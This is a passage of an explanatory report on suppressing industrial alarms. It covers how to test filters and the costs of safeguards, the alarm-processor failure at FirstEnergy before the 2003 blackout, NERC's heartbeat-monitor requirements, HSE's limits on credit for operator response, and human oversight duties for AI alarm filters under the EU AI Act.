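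Turning off a filter during a flood could be dangerous. A safer test leaves the full list on the screen while the software records which alarms it would have hidden. If the filter would have hidden 12 of the 400 alarms that operators acted on, its error rate for those alarms is 3%. This method misses any important alarm that the operators were too busy to notice, so it works best in quiet periods.

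### Safeguards and their costs

Tests find losses after the fact. Several design features can limit the losses, though each takes up some of the attention that suppression saved.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Some conditions are always shown | A rule hides a severe hazard | More false alarms |
| Suppression expires | Staff forget a hidden alarm | Nuisance alarms return |
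| A visible count of hidden alerts | Operators mistake a filtered screen for a quiet plant | Space on the screen and some attention |
| One step back to the source | A group or summary gives a wrong impression | Storage and software work |
| A signal that the alert system is working | The system fails silently | One more component that can fail |

The list of conditions that are always shown has to stay short. If it contains 100 alarms that each go off falsely once a month, the operator gets about three false alarms a day. With 1,000 such alarms, the operator gets about 33, more than a fifth of the 150 alarms a day that ISA-18.2 describes as likely to be acceptable.

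Expiry times have a similar drawback. If twenty alarms are shelved for eight hours at a time and their faults remain, the operator gets 60 returning alarms a day, some of which may come during an alarm flood. The software could instead present them as one list at each shift change, so the incoming operator decides which to shelve again. HSE doesn't specify a method, but it wants controls that return suppressed alarms to service when they are relevant to the plant's operation.

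A count of hidden alerts works best when it separates severity levels. A total such as "285,000 alerts hidden" looks the same every day, but "three high-priority alerts hidden, usually none" gives the operator a reason to look. The count should link to the alerts, and each alert to its raw reading, so that the operator doesn't have to search. The Halden crews' reluctance to scroll suggests that busy operators may not use these links, but the links at least make a check possible in the few seconds they have.

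### The alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) calls it the worst in North American history. Nearly two hours before it spread, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had stopped working, and the control room did not know. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

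| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm program stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly disconnected; FirstEnergy has no alarm for it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
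| 15:32 | Another line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| About 16:06 | The failure begins to spread across the grid |

The program apparently stalled while processing one alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The automatic transfer to the backup server didn't help because it copied the program in its stalled state. When the servers failed, they paged the computer staff, but the staff did not tell the control room. After the restart, the server's checks showed every expected process running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in.

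Most of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting correct data while the alarms were down. If the operators had known about the failure, they could have checked the screens by hand, though slowly and with difficulty. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed, and when the neighbouring company phoned, an operator dismissed its report as inaccurate or irrelevant. By the time they learned of the failure, the grid was so precarious that they decided against a full restart, which would have left them with even less information while it ran.

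That same afternoon, the Midwest ISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the region, did receive alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment. But the alarms named circuit breakers, and clicking on one did not show the underlying information, so an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. The operators missed the alarms. They did not discover that the first line had disconnected until that evening, when they reviewed the breaker log.

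The alarm failure was one cause among several. According to The Register, the task force put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body that sets reliability rules for the North American grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds people and organisations responsible. Both accounts are compatible with a simple technical remedy, a function that warns operators when the alarms stop, which FirstEnergy's system lacked.

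Such a function is now compulsory. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the examples of "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors, which raise an alert if the alarm processor stops sending a regular signal. The monitor and the processor must be separate enough that a stall in one does not stall the other.

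A heartbeat that showed only that the program was running might have missed the Ohio failure, as the server's own checks did. A stronger method is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute and warn the operator if it doesn't come out within, say, two minutes. That would have exposed the stall before 14:20. This method also creates 1,440 test alarms a day, which the software has to keep off the operator's list without hiding anything else.

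### How much safety an operator's response can provide

Even if the alarm system works and hides nothing important, the operator may fail to respond correctly. According to HSE, the usual assumption for a well-designed system is that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regular reviews, one failure in 100 may be achievable, but HSE says companies should not claim a lower failure rate than that.

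Suppose a control fault would cause a vessel to overfill and explode once every ten years if nobody intervened, and the tolerable rate is one such explosion every 10,000 years. The risk then has to fall by a factor of 1,000. An operator's response normally reduces it by a factor of 10, and at best by 100. The rest of the reduction has to come from something that doesn't depend on the operator, such as an automatic shutdown or a relief valve.

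Suppression can reduce even this modest credit. If a filter hides the alarm 10% of the time, and the operator fails 10% of the time when the alarm does appear, the combined failure rate is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

The risk then falls by a factor of about 5 instead of 10. The best operators, who fail only 1% of the time, would reduce it by a factor of about 9 instead of 100, because the filter would cause nearly all the failures. A plant that wants credit for a factor of 100 therefore needs evidence that the filter and the operator together fail less than 1% of the time. That would take about 300 inserted tests without a failure.

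Many plants have no such evidence. Atkinson writes that safety studies often assume the one-in-ten failure rate without real justification. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says that any alarm credited with reducing the risk of a major accident needs extra documentation, training, maintenance and testing. If a company claims that the alarm reduces risk by more than a factor of 10, which means a failure rate below one in ten, the alarm and the operator count as a safety system and must meet the stricter standard for such systems.

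EEMUA's guide, as HSE summarises it, adds that these safety alarms should be independent of the ordinary control system, have the highest priority and stay on view while they are active. The operator should have a simple written response for each one. For these alarms, the guide therefore rules out most of the compression described in earlier sections.

### Rules on review and change

IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 are the two main documents on industrial alarms. IEC 62682 contains requirements, while EEMUA 191 is only guidance, according to a practical guide from the chemical engineers' professional body (IChemE, 2021). Like ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 covers an alarm's whole life, including monitoring, change control and periodic audits. Under this approach, an engineer who adds a suppression rule should record it, give a reason and get approval, as with any other change to the alarm system.

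British sites with major accident hazards also answer to HSE. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, explain that HSE requires evidence that alarm systems were properly designed and are continually reviewed. In its guidance, HSE recommends monitoring alarm rates, response times, workload, long-standing and nuisance alarms, and operators' opinions of the system.

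A site could collect every figure on that list and still not know what share of important alarms suppression has hidden. Nixon and Johnson, human factors inspectors at HSE, warn that alarm metrics taken alone may conceal operators' actual workload. They also expect that AI tools for ranking alarms or finding patterns in them will need regulatory scrutiny.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of that scrutiny will come from the AI Act. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

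- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

An operator can hardly monitor a filter for anomalies, or reverse its decisions, without access to the alerts it has hidden. A filter that permanently deleted alerts would therefore be difficult to reconcile with these duties under the article, although the article doesn't mention suppressed alerts or set a maximum miss rate.

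*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the rule on over-reliance for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this criticism and suggest that reducing operators' workload achieves more than warning them about over-reliance.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components of electricity, gas and water supply. The date for AI in regulated products under Annex I is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt until their design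 changes significantly.

The same regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. An alarm filter marketed as a way to save operators time may therefore fall outside Article 14, even if it can hide a gas alarm.
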